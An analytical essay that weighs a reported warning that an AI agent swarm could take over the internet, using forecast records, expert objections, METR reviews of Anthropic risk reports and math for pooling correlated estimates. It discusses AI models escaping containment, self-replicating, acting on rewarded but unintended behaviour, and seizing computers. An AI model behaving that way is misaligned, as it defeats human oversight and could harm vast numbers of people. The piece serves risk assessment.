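| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
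|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed in general, probably missed at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | About true at Anthropic by Cherny's account |
| May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Still open |
| January 2026 | "Powerful AI" could arrive in one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Still open |
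| September 2026 | A swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | Still open |

Extending the new deadline in the same proportion, from 12 months to 20, would move it to May 2028. One forecast is weak evidence for such a correction, but it suggests that Amodei predicts real developments a little too early.

The record is weaker on the other checks. Journalists and critics picked these forecasts because they were striking, so the list is incomplete. Amodei attached no probabilities, so his forecasts can't be given a Brier score. None of the forecasts that have come due concerned cyberattacks or any other harm.

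In the September essay, Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In January he forecast that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one or two years away (Fortune, 2026). In the essay containing that forecast, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He still believes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time. A warning from someone who has rejected earlier alarms is more informative than one from someone who has always wanted AI development to stop.

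### Who gains from the warning

President Trump responded on 14 September by posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was accusing people of deceiving the public, and he gave no technical reason to think the danger was small. He had long opposed strict regulation of AI and would probably have dismissed the warning whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio of his remark is close to 1. He also said that only China was happy about efforts to restrain AI. That could be a good argument against slowing down, but it has no bearing on what a swarm could do.

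Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense. But if the rules really would ruin Anthropic, Amodei's call for them is a reason to think he is sincere, because he would lose a great deal by raising a false alarm.

The actual price looks lower. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
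2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which does not slow its own training. Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front of the race might benefit from limits that also bind its rivals. On the other hand, Anthropic was about to sell shares, and technology investors do not usually pay more for slower growth. Some stocks slipped the following Monday on the prospect of less building. The warning probably cost Anthropic something, but not enough to show that Amodei was right.

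Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised the same access for evaluators at OpenAI. The two men are rivals, but they sell similar products and would face the same rules, so Altman's support should not count as a second independent opinion. Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei, and when Trump phoned him during a podcast interview that Monday, they agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Their opinions have the same weakness, because Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold and Trump wants the data centres built.

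### What security specialists object to

Specialists outside the AI companies gave more useful reasons for doubt, mainly about computing power. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because the hijacked devices do the work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and the computers to run them, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company that owns a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and if the swarm uses an open model instead, somebody has to pay for the computing.

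John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how to control AI models, made a similar point to Ortutay. The best models need huge data centres, and few places could host them. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

The objection works best against a botnet in which every hijacked computer runs its own copy of the model. A swarm might instead run in a few data centres and direct simple malicious programs on millions of ordinary machines. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggested that agents could get computing power from a cloud provider that did not know who its customer was. Lee's leash would still exist, but someone would have to find out where the swarm was running before they could use it.

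Dhamani objects that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so no single method of attack would capture all of it. This is a strong argument against the word "entire" but a weaker one against the damage figure. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024 a faulty update from just one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

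Other sceptics dispute the cause of the summer's incidents. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents did what their training rewarded and that security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence. If they are right, companies could prevent a repeat with better test environments. But this does not refute Amodei's claim about capability, since a swarm can do the same damage however it escapes.

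Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept could become reality. The complaint is fair, but it supports uncertainty rather than a probability near zero, because Notch did not show that such a swarm could not arise.

Security companies profit when customers fear attacks, so scepticism from Dhamani and Notch goes somewhat against their interests, while Madduluri's alarm suits his. The PHP scare that October also supports the sceptics, since the predicted mass attacks did not follow in the first ten days. But the attackers in that case did not have AI companies' best unreleased models.

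### Evidence from inside the companies

Outsiders got a partial check on 20 October, when the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

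Although a sceptic could quote the conclusion, the reasons behind it could support a worried reader. Those reasons matter more here because Amodei's claim was about a swarm with more capability and the same misalignment. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with every stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

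METR's review was limited because the evaluators worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR later got much more access. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That gives some support to Amodei's other reason for slowing down, that AI had begun to help build its successors.

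The most alarming testimony came on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). According to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

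These people risked their jobs or their standing by talking, which makes them more credible. But they were anonymous, so a reader can't check which of them had seen the tests and which had only heard about them. The number of worried sources also doesn't show how many of their colleagues were calm. Their testimony is about whether the model can be controlled, and a model can be very hard to control without being able to hold 100 million computers.

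OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither answer was a denial. Together, the article and METR's review add credibility to Amodei's premise that capability is growing faster than control, but neither source describes a swarm that could carry out the takeover.

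### Counting opinions that are not independent

Two dozen sources may be less evidence than the handful of named sceptics in the news reports, because people who work together, see the same tests and talk to each other every day tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of *n* people makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², a measure of how far the errors spread, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A ρ of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The error of their average then has variance:

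(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent voices:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 experts with ρ = 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about two.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
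| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many people join in, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. If 25 insiders have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.9 voices. Six sceptics from different companies and universities with a correlation of 0.2 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3. (These correlations are invented.)

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%, according to Veiga. Evan Hubinger, who stayed, puts it at more than 10%. Because they worked at the same company on similar problems, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

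Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts whose outcomes are unknown, so readers have to guess it from how people formed their views. The independent first round of a Delphi study should keep ρ lower than an open letter does. People from different professions can still make the same error, as in the 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to what AI then achieved.

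The formula also treats everyone as equally well informed. One engineer who watched a model get past its containment may know more than six professors who did not. In this case, some people have the advantage of independence and others have the advantage of access to evidence.

### Pooling the estimates

Suppose a sceptical security specialist gives the capability version of Amodei's claim a 2% chance, an outside evaluator gives it 10% and a company insider gives it 30%. There are several ways to combine these figures.

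The mean is (2 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 14%. The median is 10%. A third method averages the odds instead of the probabilities, by multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

- Odds: 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.020, 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.111 and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.429
- Geometric mean of the odds: (0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.429)^(1/3) ≈ 0.099
- As a probability: 0.099 / 1.099 ≈ 9%

The methods respond differently to extreme opinions:

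| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 30% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 30% | 13% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |

The mean barely changes if the sceptic's estimate drops from 2% to 0.1%, although the second figure is a far stronger claim. The geometric mean changes noticeably, but a single estimate of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other estimates. The median stays the same in both cases, which limits the influence of a single wild guess but also of a single person who knows something important.

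The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the three has the right picture but doesn't know which one. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks all three are looking at much the same evidence and misjudging it in different directions. Amodei's warning falls between these cases because insiders have seen some evidence that the others have not. It therefore seems wise to calculate both means and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

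### How much insiders' private knowledge should count

Changing one judgement, the weight on the insider's 30%, moves the answer more than changing the method does. The other two people share the remaining weight equally:

| Weight on the insider | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| One third | 14% | 9% |
| 60% | 20% | 15% |

There is a real case for the bottom row. The results suggest that the models are years of ordinary progress ahead of what most outsiders have used. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The written evidence is hidden too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.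 Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.

The same assessment also gives a reason for restraint, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. METR had seen that evidence and still judged the risk from July's models to be low. So not all private knowledge supports alarm, and the people who have it disagree about what it means. It is also about models, while the sceptics' strongest arguments are about networks and computing power. A weight of a third to a half seems defensible, and anyone who chooses a higher one should be able to explain what insiders know about botnets.

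### A range and what would move it

The table's figures give the capability version a chance of roughly 6% to 20%. For the harm version, a capable swarm would also have to escape, try to take over computers on this scale, and get far before anyone stopped it, all by September 2027. If the chance of that is between 5% and 20%, then:

- Low end: 6% × 5% = 0.3%
- High end: 20% × 20% = 4%

The estimates of 2%, 10% and 30%, the weights, and the 5% to 20% range are illustrations, not anyone's published forecasts. Readers with different judgements can substitute their own numbers.

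The LEAP panel's forecasts, a useful check on the range, implied a 16% to 18% chance that by 2031 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Spread evenly, that is between 3% and 4% a year for all kinds of AI disaster combined, including those that criminals cause. One particular disaster should be less likely than the whole class, so the top of the range looks too high, unless the panel would have answered very differently after the summer's incidents.

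On these numbers, Amodei was right to treat the capability as a serious possibility, because even a 6% chance is high for something so damaging. Listeners who expected the internet to fall within a year, partly because he used the word "entire", inferred a much larger risk than the evidence supports.

Some observations would justify a large change:

| Observation | Effect on the range |
|---|---|
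| A model copies itself onto outside computers in a test and keeps running | Up, mainly for capability, and it would answer Thickstun's objection |
| Models as strong as today's best run on cheap, common hardware | Up, because Lee's leash would be gone |
| An AI-run attack spreads on its own and survives weeks of removal efforts | Up sharply for both versions |
| Evaluators find that stronger models are no better aligned | Up, because Amodei's second condition would hold |
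| Evaluators with full access find that stronger swarms stay contained in realistic tests | Down, mainly for harm |
| Security specialists simulate a takeover with the best models and it fails for lack of computing power | Down for both versions |

A year without a disaster would change the estimate much less. Suppose the capability version has a 14% chance of being true, and a capable swarm would have a 20% chance of causing the disaster by the deadline. If none has happened by September 2027, the chance that such a swarm exists falls only to (0.14 × 0.8) / (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86), or about 12%. If companies had slowed down or strengthened their safeguards, the estimate should fall even less. The evaluators' test results will therefore be better evidence about Amodei's warning than the absence of a disaster.
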